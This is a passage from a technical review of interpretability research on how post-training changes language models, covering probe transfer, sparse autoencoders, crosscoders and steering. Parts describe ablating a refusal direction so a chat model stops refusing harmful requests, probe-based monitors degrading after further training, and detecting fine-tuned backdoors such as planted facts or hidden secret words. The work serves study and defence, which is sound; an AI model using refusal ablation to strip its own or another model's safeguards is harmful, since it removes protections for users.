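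The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, since full post-training changes a model more than a small LoRA run does. The result also depends heavily on what the probe detects. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57 per cent of cases, compared with only 8 per cent for probes that tell XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones. Tsatsos used the same XSTest prompts, so the two studies agree fairly well on comparable material. The two studies also used different token positions. Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. Laubrock's authorship probes also had their largest drop at the final token.

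A small drop in AUROC can make a monitor much less useful. The median AUROC of Duan's harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by 10 percentage points.

Probes trained afresh on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there. Duan could also repair old probes without new labels. One way to do this is to run the same texts through both versions of the model and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones:

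h(old) ≈ M·h(new) + c

The old probe then reads the mapped activation. In Duan's tests, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 failed probes that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports more extreme failures. Its probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map of this kind restored them in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required changes other than rotation in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

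If mapping the new activations back to the old ones makes the old probe work again, the new activations still contain the information the probe detected, arranged differently. A probe's failure on the new model is therefore poor evidence that training removed a representation. But the map is fitted only to recover the old activations, so its success doesn't show that the new model's later layers still use that information. Only an intervention on the new model can test that.

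## Applying a base model's feature dictionary to the chat model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary of tens of thousands of directions, so it tests transfer much more broadly than a single truth or refusal direction does. Researchers train the SAE on one layer of the base model, freeze it and run it on the chat model's activations at the same layer. If it reconstructs them nearly as well as the base model's activations, its dictionary is still enough to describe that layer of the chat model.

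The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean |h − ĥ|² / mean |h − h̄|²

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, and h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Researchers also replace h with ĥ in the model, run the later layers on it, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

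### The first tests

In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions, using text from the Pile. Transfer worked well in Mistral-7B. Splicing the base model's SAE into the chat model raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for the chat model's own SAE. The base model's SAE left 39 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 31 per cent for the chat model's own.

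In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE left 41 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, against 24 per cent for the native SAE, yet it raised the loss less. The chat model predicts ordinary text worse than its base model does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29), so an SAE that moves the activations closer to the base model's could lose detail and still improve the predictions. A low loss on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that the SAE captured whatever post-training changed.

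The base SAE failed to transfer to the chat model in the first version of Gemma 2B, where splicing it in raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues found that this model's base and chat weights differ unusually much, and they think this explains the failure.

All these figures exclude activations with extremely large norms, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total and occur mostly at special tokens and newlines. The SAEs reconstructed these activations badly in the other model. When they were included, the Mistral base SAE left 68 per cent of the chat model's variance unexplained. Further training on 5 million activations from the chat model reduced this to 35 per cent, whereas training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

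### Six models at three depths

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the test on two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of the way through the network. They trained their SAEs on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, 100 of which are active at any token.

Replacing SlimPajama with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5 percentage points while the activations still came from the base model. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 points. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from post-training. Even in the base model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on pretraining text is worse at reconstructing activations on conversations.

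SAEs trained on the chat model's activations on conversations did about 9 points better than the transferred ones, though they were trained on a quarter as much text. This gap again combines the effects of changing the training text and changing the model. Separating these effects would require an SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations.

Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, also raises the FVU. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's public SAE for Gemma 2 2B to pruned versions of the model. The FVU rose from 0.267 before pruning to 0.283 when a careful method removed 30 per cent of the weights, and to 0.369 when a cruder method removed the same share. A model learns nothing new from being pruned, so the rise of 2 to 3 points after post-training is not in itself a sign of new representations.

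Transfer degraded least in the Qwen2.5 models. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in the base models' training data, which fits what Alibaba disclosed about that data. But Qwen 1.5 very probably had instruction data in its pretraining too, and its base SAE transferred less well than Mistral's. On the same text, the SAE left 15 points more variance unexplained in the Qwen 1.5 chat model than in the base model, compared with 7 points more in Mistral. The Qwen 1.5 result comes from one very small model, but it suggests that chat data in pretraining doesn't guarantee easy transfer.

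Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *DLM-Scope* that base SAEs also mostly carry over in Dream-7B. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

### Feature drift

Kissane and colleagues took the success of transfer as a sign that base and chat activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity isn't the whole explanation. They ran both models of each pair on the same 10 million tokens and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17 per cent of the total, depending on the layer. For these tokens they computed two ratios:

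explained ratio = mean |h(chat) − ĥ(chat)|² / mean |h(chat) − h(base)|²

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that post-training mostly keeps the set of features but changes which inputs activate them. This is a version of the reweighting view.

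The explained ratio shows that an SAE can work where the activations differ, but it is weaker evidence that the difference consists of features the base model already had. At a ratio of 0.5, the SAE's error is half as large as the entire change between the models, so a substantial part of the change could be new. The SAE may also make a similar error on any activation. Comparing the error with the SAE's error on the base model's activations at the same tokens would help to settle this.

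The intersection ratio has a similar weakness. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens where the activations differ a lot, and very different activations usually turn on different latents, whatever made them differ.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured the same contrast between activations and latents during training. He started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, so the study concerns further fine-tuning rather than the step from base to chat. He fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with their original values, but the latents of an SAE trained on the original model changed much more, especially in later layers. At layer 22, the latents' similarity fell to 0.557 after training on inference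 and to about 0.71 after training on mathematics or refusal.

Chopra concludes that meaning changes a lot even though activations stay stable. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of their length. SAE latents also switch on at a threshold, so even a small shift can turn some of them on or off. Chopra doesn't report the effect of a random shift of the same size, which would show how much of the drop in similarity to expect anyway.

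He also concludes, from a misleading count, that safety training is unusual in mainly affecting early layers. He counted 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, but he got these totals by listing the top ten latents for each direction of change that switched unusually many latents on or off. The totals differ only because he found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by latent similarity, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 (similarity of 0.707 against 0.898), as the other tasks did.

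### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues then tested whether feature drift could explain refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction r as usual and tried to rebuild it from the base SAE's dictionary. To choose the ingredients, they measured how much more active each latent was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. They took the top k latents from each model and fitted non-negative weights wᵢ to minimise

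|r − (w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ)|²

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. With 64 latents chosen in the chat model, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with r. With 64 chosen in the base model, it reached 0.34. Only 5 latents were on both lists.

The difference was much larger when the team used the rebuilt directions to intervene on the chat model. Ablating the direction rebuilt from chat-chosen latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as ablating r itself. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. Ablating the direction rebuilt from base-chosen latents left about 70 per cent of responses safe, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5 per cent of the harmless requests.

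Ablation works surprisingly well for a cosine of 0.51. At any one layer, removing the rebuilt direction takes away only 0.51², or 26 per cent, of a signal that lies along r. If refusal depended on all of r, most refusal should survive. The 64 latents probably capture the part of r that causes refusal, and much of the rest probably reflects other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues likewise found that quite different directions can steer refusal about equally well.

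The chat-chosen latents come from a dictionary trained only on the base model, so the base model's activations do vary along their directions. This supports reusing the dictionary. But Galichin and colleagues intervened only on the chat model, so we don't know whether these latents can cause refusals in the base model. The chat template could also account for some of the difference between the two lists of latents, because the team measured the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a newline after a plain-text request.

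Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, got a much higher figure for the same chat model, so the cosine of 0.51 may not mean that the base dictionary lacks much of the refusal direction. They used Google's public SAEs, trained on the base model, and also trained copies of them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Study | Dictionary | Latents used | Cosine with the refusal direction |
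|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Base model, pretraining text | 64, chosen in the base model | 0.34 |
| Galichin and colleagues | Base model, pretraining text | 64, chosen in the chat model | 0.51 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Google's base model SAE | All | 0.86 |
| Yeo and colleagues | The same SAE, trained further on conversations | All | 0.98 |

Yeo and colleagues compared the refusal direction r with its reconstruction by the whole SAE. The standard version of this test passes the harmful and harmless activations through the SAE and takes the difference in means of the outputs. Every latent can contribute, including those more active on harmless requests, which Galichin and colleagues' method leaves out. The 0.86 therefore measures how much of the refusal direction the base dictionary can express at all, while the 0.51 measures how much a short list of latents can express.

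Further training on conversations raised the cosine from 0.86 to 0.98, which means the share of the squared length captured rose from 74 to 96 per cent. The missing part could be something post-training added to the model, or something the base model already had but the SAE had not learned from its training text.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up by Kissane's group, suggests that the text used to train an SAE affects how well it captures refusal. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Harmful requests are rare in web text, so devoting a latent to them would do little to reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on it. In the SAE trained on the Pile, the latent closest to refusal responded to words such as "bomb".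 In an SAE trained on conversations, the closest latent responded to the template markers after a harmful request, and ablating that latent alone suppressed refusals slightly better than ablating the refusal direction. The result may not hold for a base model without instruction data in its pretraining.

### How much a large dictionary can fit

Good reconstruction may mean that the two models share concepts, or only that a large dictionary is flexible. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 28 directions for each of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE can use a different set of 100 latents for every token.

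*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this flexibility on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of its two settings, four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which *Feature Drift* used, recovered 43 per cent. On real activations, SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were held at or near random starting values still explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for normal SAEs.

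An SAE's latents are also only one possible list of a model's concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their features. The features learned by TopK SAEs varied more with the starting weights than those learned by an older design.

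A low FVU in the chat model is therefore weak evidence that post-training created no new concepts. One control would be to train an SAE with near-random directions on the base model and apply it to the chat model. If its FVU also rose by only 2 to 3 points, the small rise that Galichin and colleagues found would reflect the flexibility of large dictionaries. Their refusal result is stronger evidence of reuse because it depends on the effect of removing particular features.

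FVU is also an average over all tokens. A new concept that is active only at the few tokens before an answer could completely change the model's behaviour but raise FVU by only a fraction of a point. A base model's dictionary can still show which old features a fine-tuned model uses more, and OpenAI has used one from the GPT-4o base model this way. But it has no entry for a concept that the base model lacked. This is one reason why Minder, Dumas and colleagues used dictionaries trained on both models at once in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

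## Crosscoders and the search for latents that only the chat model has

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from both models, so it can have latents for concepts that only the chat model represents. Such a latent should help reconstruct the chat model's activations and contribute nothing to reconstructing the base model's. Counting these latents is meant to measure how many concepts post-training added, but the first counts were far too high, and the corrected ones are still hard to interpret.

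### One strength, two directions

Run both models on the same text and take their activations, h(base) and h(chat), at the same layer and token. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each latent j from the two activations together:

fⱼ(x) = max(0, eⱼ(base)·h(base) + eⱼ(chat)·h(chat) + bⱼ)

The vectors eⱼ determine which activations switch the latent on. Each latent also has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild the two activations separately:

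ĥ(base) = c(base) + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base)

ĥ(chat) = c(chat) + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat)

A latent is therefore always on or off for both models together. Only its directions can differ. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained theirs to minimise

L = |h(base) − ĥ(base)|² + |h(chat) − ĥ(chat)|² + μ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) ( |dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)| )

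The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero, and the constant μ sets its weight.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions instead of taking the length of both vectors joined into one, √(|dⱼ(base)|² + |dⱼ(chat)|²). When one direction is much shorter than the other, shrinking it to zero would barely reduce the joined length. With the sum, shortening a direction by a given amount lowers the penalty equally however short it already is, so training tends to shrink a short direction to zero. Lindsey and colleagues wanted this effect because it produces latents that belong to only one model.

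To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ ( 1 + ( |dⱼ(chat)| − |dⱼ(base)| ) / max( |dⱼ(chat)|, |dⱼ(base)| ) )

This relative norm difference is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its value is from 0 to 0.1, shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it is from 0.9 to 1. A latent with directions of length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model has a value of ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.9, so it just counts as chat-only.

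### The first counts

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand belonged only to the base model, a similar number belonged only to the finished model, and the two models shared the rest. The two exclusive groups together made up about 1 per cent of the dictionary. The work was preliminary, and the team could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents.

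In almost all the shared latents, the base and chat models' directions pointed the same way, but in a few thousand they were barely aligned or even opposite. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these concepts from the base model in a new way. There are about as many of these latents as chat-only ones, so looking only at chat-only latents could miss much of what post-training changed.

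In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues looked into why the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on texts with nothing obvious in common. The team reproduced the higher firing rate with artificial activations built from known features, using a dictionary of 1,024 entries for 700 features. When the dictionary had far more entries than there were true features, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones.

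The likely reason is that shared and exclusive latents compete for a limited number of dictionary entries. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. In a dictionary that is too small, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts at once to bring enough benefit to be learned. Real models probably contain many more concepts than any current dictionary has entries.

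The team also kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in both models, which was suspicious because post-training is unlikely to remove exactly as many concepts as it adds. The exclusive latents they could interpret fired in similar contexts in both models, such as chatbot conversations. When the team simulated features that both models have but that activate at different times in each, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. They consider this a plausible partial explanation for the real models. If it is right, many chat-only latents are concepts the base model also has, which the chat model uses in different contexts.

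### How shared concepts end up labelled chat-only

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, at layer 13 of 26. They trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on a mixture of web text and conversations. It had 3,176 chat-only latents, but many of these did not seem to mean anything, and the team traced the problem to two flaws in the L1 penalty.

They call the first flaw complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, so that the best directions without any penalty would have length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The relative norm difference would be 0.85, and the latent would not count as chat-only. Now add the penalty, with the latent firing at strength f. The base direction's length b has to minimise

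f²(0.3 − b)² + μ f b

which gives b = 0.3 − μ/(2f). The chat direction shrinks by the same amount. If μ/(2f) is 0.3, the chat direction keeps a length of 0.7 and the base direction vanishes. The latent now scores 1, although the base model's activations still contain the concept. The missing part of the base activation ends up in the reconstruction error.

The second flaw, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. A shared latent with strength f adds f(|d(base)| + |d(chat)|) to the sparsity penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together at the same strength add the same amount, f|d(base)| + f|d(chat)|, and reconstruct both activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. In this case the base model's reconstruction does include the concept, but through the base-only latent.

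### Latent Scaling

To find the false labels, Minder and colleagues ignored the base direction and tested whether the base model's activations contain the chat direction at the tokens where the latent fires. For each latent, they looked for the number β that best fits its contribution to the activations h(xᵢ) over many tokens:

minimise Σᵢ | β f(xᵢ) d(chat) − h(xᵢ) |²

If d(chat) has length 1 and pᵢ is the projection h(xᵢ)·d(chat), the solution is

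β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) pᵢ / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

They compute this for each model and take the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the direction is missing from the base activations, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They use a ratio because overlap with the directions of other concepts can by itself raise β(base) above zero.

Suppose a latent labelled chat-only has strengths (2, 0, 4) on three tokens, and the base activations project onto its direction as (1, 0, 2). Then

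β(base) = (2·1 + 0·0 + 4·2) / (2² + 0² + 4²) = 10/20 = 0.5

If the chat activations project as (2, 0, 4), β(chat) is 20/20 = 1, and ν is 0.5. The latent is half present in the base model, so the "chat-only" label is wrong.

A ratio of 0.5 can also arise when the base model has the concept at full strength, but at only one of the two tokens where the latent fires. With strengths (3, 0, 3) and base projections (3, 0, 0), β(base) is 9/18, again 0.5. Post-training made the concept active in more places here, rather than making it stronger as in the first example. Both changes fit the reweighting view, but ν doesn't distinguish them.

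Two variants of the ratio distinguish the two flaws. The first comes from fitting the latent to what remains of each activation after subtracting the other latents' contributions, and a high value suggests shrinkage. The second comes from fitting the latent to the reconstructions, and a high value suggests decoupling. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder failed this test.

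### Replacing the penalty

The remedy was a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps its strengths sparse without penalizing the lengths of directions. For each batch of tokens, it ranks all the latents by fⱼ(|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)|), keeps the highest so that an average of k per token remain, and sets the others to zero. Minder and colleagues used k = 100 for Gemma. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a short base direction toward zero. The limit on active latents also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the two halves take up two of the 100 places.

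They tested both designs on three pairs of base and chat models and on two models that other developers had fine-tuned for a special purpose. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Comparison | L1: found only in the later model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: found only in the later model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
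| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | n/a |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | n/a |

The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma are 0.2 per cent of the dictionary, but this figure depends a lot on the threshold. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 and 979 had both below 0.4. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, the counts were 13 and 201. So the BatchTopK crosscoder has more latents that are largely absent from the base activations, even though far fewer of its latents are classed as chat-only.

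The count of chat-only latents may also be too low. BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because one that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the top latents separately for each model. This gave more chat-only latents, but most of the extra ones were products of decoupling.

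The zero in the last row fits Tsatsos's finding that reinforcement learning alone barely rotated the directions he measured. But neither that zero nor the one for medical training is strong evidence that the extra training added nothing, because a crosscoder that favours shared latents could easily miss a small change.

The shared latents deserve more attention. Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder had 62,373 of them, and in 39 per cent, or about 24,000, the cosine similarity between the base and chat directions was 0.9 or lower. Some of that difference may be noise in latents that rarely fire. But these 24,000 latents may have rotated to some degree, compared with 134 that are chat-only, and Minder and colleagues left them largely unexplored.

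### Finishing the computation in the chat model

A latent can be absent from the base model and still have no effect on what the chat model writes. To test for effects, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added the chat-model contributions of a set S of latents,

h(S) = h(base) + Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat), summed over the latents in S

and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and those of the ordinary chat model, on 512 conversations with answers that the chat model had written.

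Without any added latents, the changes in the first 13 layers determine the size of the gap. Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's closed 59 per cent of that gap over full answers and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens measured. The chat model's own activations would close it completely. The first token of each answer was not measured. Both crosscoder designs gave nearly the same figures.

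Next, they ranked the 3,176 most chat-leaning latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder by relative norm difference. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half 6 per cent. Some advantage is expected, because latents with a larger difference between their two directions move the base activation further. But in the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse until the team ranked the latents by Latent Scaling instead. So the L1 crosscoder had also found many of the important latents, but mixed them with false ones.

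The hybrid is easier to turn into a chat model than a base model would be. All its later layers come from the chat model, so the test can't show whether the base model's own later layers would respond to the same latents. The strengths fⱼ also depend partly on the chat model's activations on the same text, so the base model gets the right latents at the right tokens, even if the chat model learned when to use them only in post-training.

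The crosscoder also misses a lot. In the opposite test, Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full answers, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did, but over the first nine tokens it closed less than half as much. The crosscoder therefore captures how an answer begins much better than how it continues. Base and chat models also differ most over those first tokens, where the KL divergence is more than three times as high as over the whole answer.

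### What the chat-only latents respond to

The chat-only latents of Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. Several concern refusal, including one that fires on requests for harmful instructions and another that fires on stereotypes. The stereotype latent reached a strength of 48 on a user's remark about not liking French people and stayed at 0 on a question about building a bomb. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have partly different directions.

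One latent fires when the user asks about the model's own feelings or experiences. Its strength was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another fires when the user has stated something false. Others respond to jokes, to missing information, to requests for a summary or a rewrite, and to how long the user wants the answer to be. The team formed these interpretations from examples and then tested them on prompts they wrote. This makes the interpretations better supported than labels based only on the strongest examples, though they cover only some of the latents.

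Most of these concepts concern the user's request and what kind of answer it calls for. One would expect post-training to add or strengthen them, but few are new to a base model, because people also notice jokes, point out errors and refuse to help in the internet text it was trained on.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the template tokens that separate the turns. To test how much the chat model's behaviour depends on these tokens, Minder and colleagues built another hybrid that used the chat model's activations at layer 13 for the template tokens and the base model's for all the others. The remaining KL divergence was 0.24 over full answers and 0.51 over the first nine tokens, as low as or slightly lower than with the most chat-specific half of the latents. A few tokens with no content of their own therefore account for much of the difference between the models.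 Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal dropped when they left out the tokens after the request is a special case of this.

The template result suggests that counting chat-only latents can overstate how many new concepts post-training adds. Pretraining on ordinary documents does not train a base model to summarize the request at a template marker. If post-training teaches the model to copy existing information about the request to that position, the crosscoder will find latents that are active there only in the chat model, even though they represent no new concept.

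The chat template may affect how many chat-only latents a crosscoder finds. Kissane and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, but used plain labels for the user and the assistant instead of Gemma's template. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, though its smaller dictionary may be part of the reason. For the Llama models, Minder and colleagues replaced several template tokens with ordinary characters because the base and chat versions embed these tokens very differently, so the Llama and Gemma counts are not strictly comparable.

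### Reserving latents for each model

Crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, so one solution is to reserve some latents for features that only one model has. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this indirectly, by forcing about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to be shared and giving these a much lower penalty so that they could absorb what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a clear meaning. In a comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most of them concerned chatbot behaviour and the use of software tools.

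Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the latents of their dedicated feature crosscoder into three sets before training: one for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. The crosscoder reconstructs A's activations from the A-only and shared latents, and B's from the B-only and shared latents, so an A-only latent's direction in model B is exactly zero. In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent's direction in either model is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to use latents that come close.

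They tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. In all three designs, the exclusive concepts appeared later in training than the shared ones.

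For real models, where nobody knows the true concepts, they measured exclusivity without the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a latent's direction, and steered both models. Another language model then judged how similar the effects were. The effects of the dedicated latents were more likely not to transfer. This is essentially the transfer test from earlier sections, and it would be a sensible check on chat-only latents too.

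So far, Jiralerspong and Bricken have used the method to compare unrelated chat models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A drawback for comparing base and chat models is that the researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive, for instance 5 per cent, so their number doesn't show how much post-training added. To find that out, one would have to check each latent separately.

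Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that all these designs fail when fine-tuning changes only something narrow, such as planting a false fact or training the model to hide a secret word. Such changes are small and rare, so leaving them out hardly raises the reconstruction error. They add a term to the loss that penalises errors in the difference between the two activations, and only the non-shared latents may help to predict that difference:

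|( h(tuned) − h(base) ) − Σⱼ fⱼ ( dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base) )|², summed over the non-shared latents

They also train on answers written by each of the two models, which makes the differences more frequent. They report finding latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models with known changes, but they did no better than a method that works directly with activation differences and uses no dictionary. Most of the ten were already chat models before the extra training, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary crosscoders miss between base and chat models. It does show that finding no chat-only latents is weak evidence that nothing changed.

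### Sparse autoencoders on the difference

A simpler approach is to drop the two sets of directions and train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on a small model and defines the difference as

δ = h(tuned) − h(base)

The SAE has the usual form, with δ in place of h. Anything both models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary can represent what changed.

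In 2025, researchers trained an SAE on the difference between the chat and base activations, using the same layer of the same two Gemma models. In the hybrid test, the latents of this difference SAE closed 88 per cent of the gap in KL divergence over full answers, against about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent. Some of this advantage comes from the design, because adding the whole difference to the base activation gives the chat activation exactly. An SAE trained to rebuild the difference is therefore trained on nearly the same task as the test.

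Single latents from such SAEs can also control recognisable behaviour. Another group found that subtracting one latent stopped the chat model from playing a role, and that adding a different one made it express uncertainty about questions with definite answers. These were hand-picked examples from a short project.

### New concepts and old ones in new places

A crosscoder gives no way to distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that now activates in different places, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. Latent Scaling doesn't solve this, because it uses only the tokens where the latent fires. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, but at some tokens only the chat model activates it. An ideal crosscoder would have a shared latent for the tokens where both models use the concept and a chat-only latent for the tokens where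 only the chat model does. The base activations don't contain the direction at the chat-only latent's tokens, so that latent gets a ratio near 0 and counts as chat-specific, even though the base model uses the same direction at other tokens.

The latent for false statements by the user could be a case of this. Du and colleagues' truth direction worked almost equally well in base and chat models, so the base model can already represent whether a statement is false. Post-training may only have made this information active at the end of the user's turn. Galichin and colleagues' feature drift is the same idea applied to a whole dictionary.

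Minder and colleagues found some direct evidence for such reuse. In the L1 crosscoder, they identified 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they almost never fired together. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

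In the BatchTopK crosscoder, by contrast, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model, so the 134 are unlikely to be near-copies of single directions in the dictionary that the base model already had. They could still be combinations of several such directions, since Galichin and colleagues partly rebuilt the refusal direction from a base model's dictionary. Some might also copy a base-model direction that the crosscoder left out, because it has room for only some of the model's concepts.

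An SAE trained on activation differences can't distinguish a new concept from a new use of an old one, because both appear as a change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose a more promising approach, which is to start from the base model's dictionary and train it further on the fine-tuned model. Each latent then has a known starting point, so one can track how far it moves.

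Researchers can also add a chat-only latent's direction to the base model's activations. Kassem and colleagues include this step in their procedure to test whether the base model already had a capability but did not express it. If the base model then behaves like the chat model, its later layers were already able to use the direction, whether or not its own activations ever point in that direction.

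## Steering base models towards chat and reasoning behaviour

Crosscoders and sparse autoencoders decompose the difference between two models into many directions. A researcher can instead average the whole difference and add the resulting vector to the base model while it generates text. This tests whether the base model's own later layers can turn the vector into chat behaviour, whereas the crosscoder hybrid test used the chat model's later layers.

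### The average difference as a steering vector

The researcher runs both models on the same tokens, subtracts the base activation from the chat activation at one layer, and averages the result:

v = mean over texts of [ mean over tokens of ( h(chat) − h(base) ) ]

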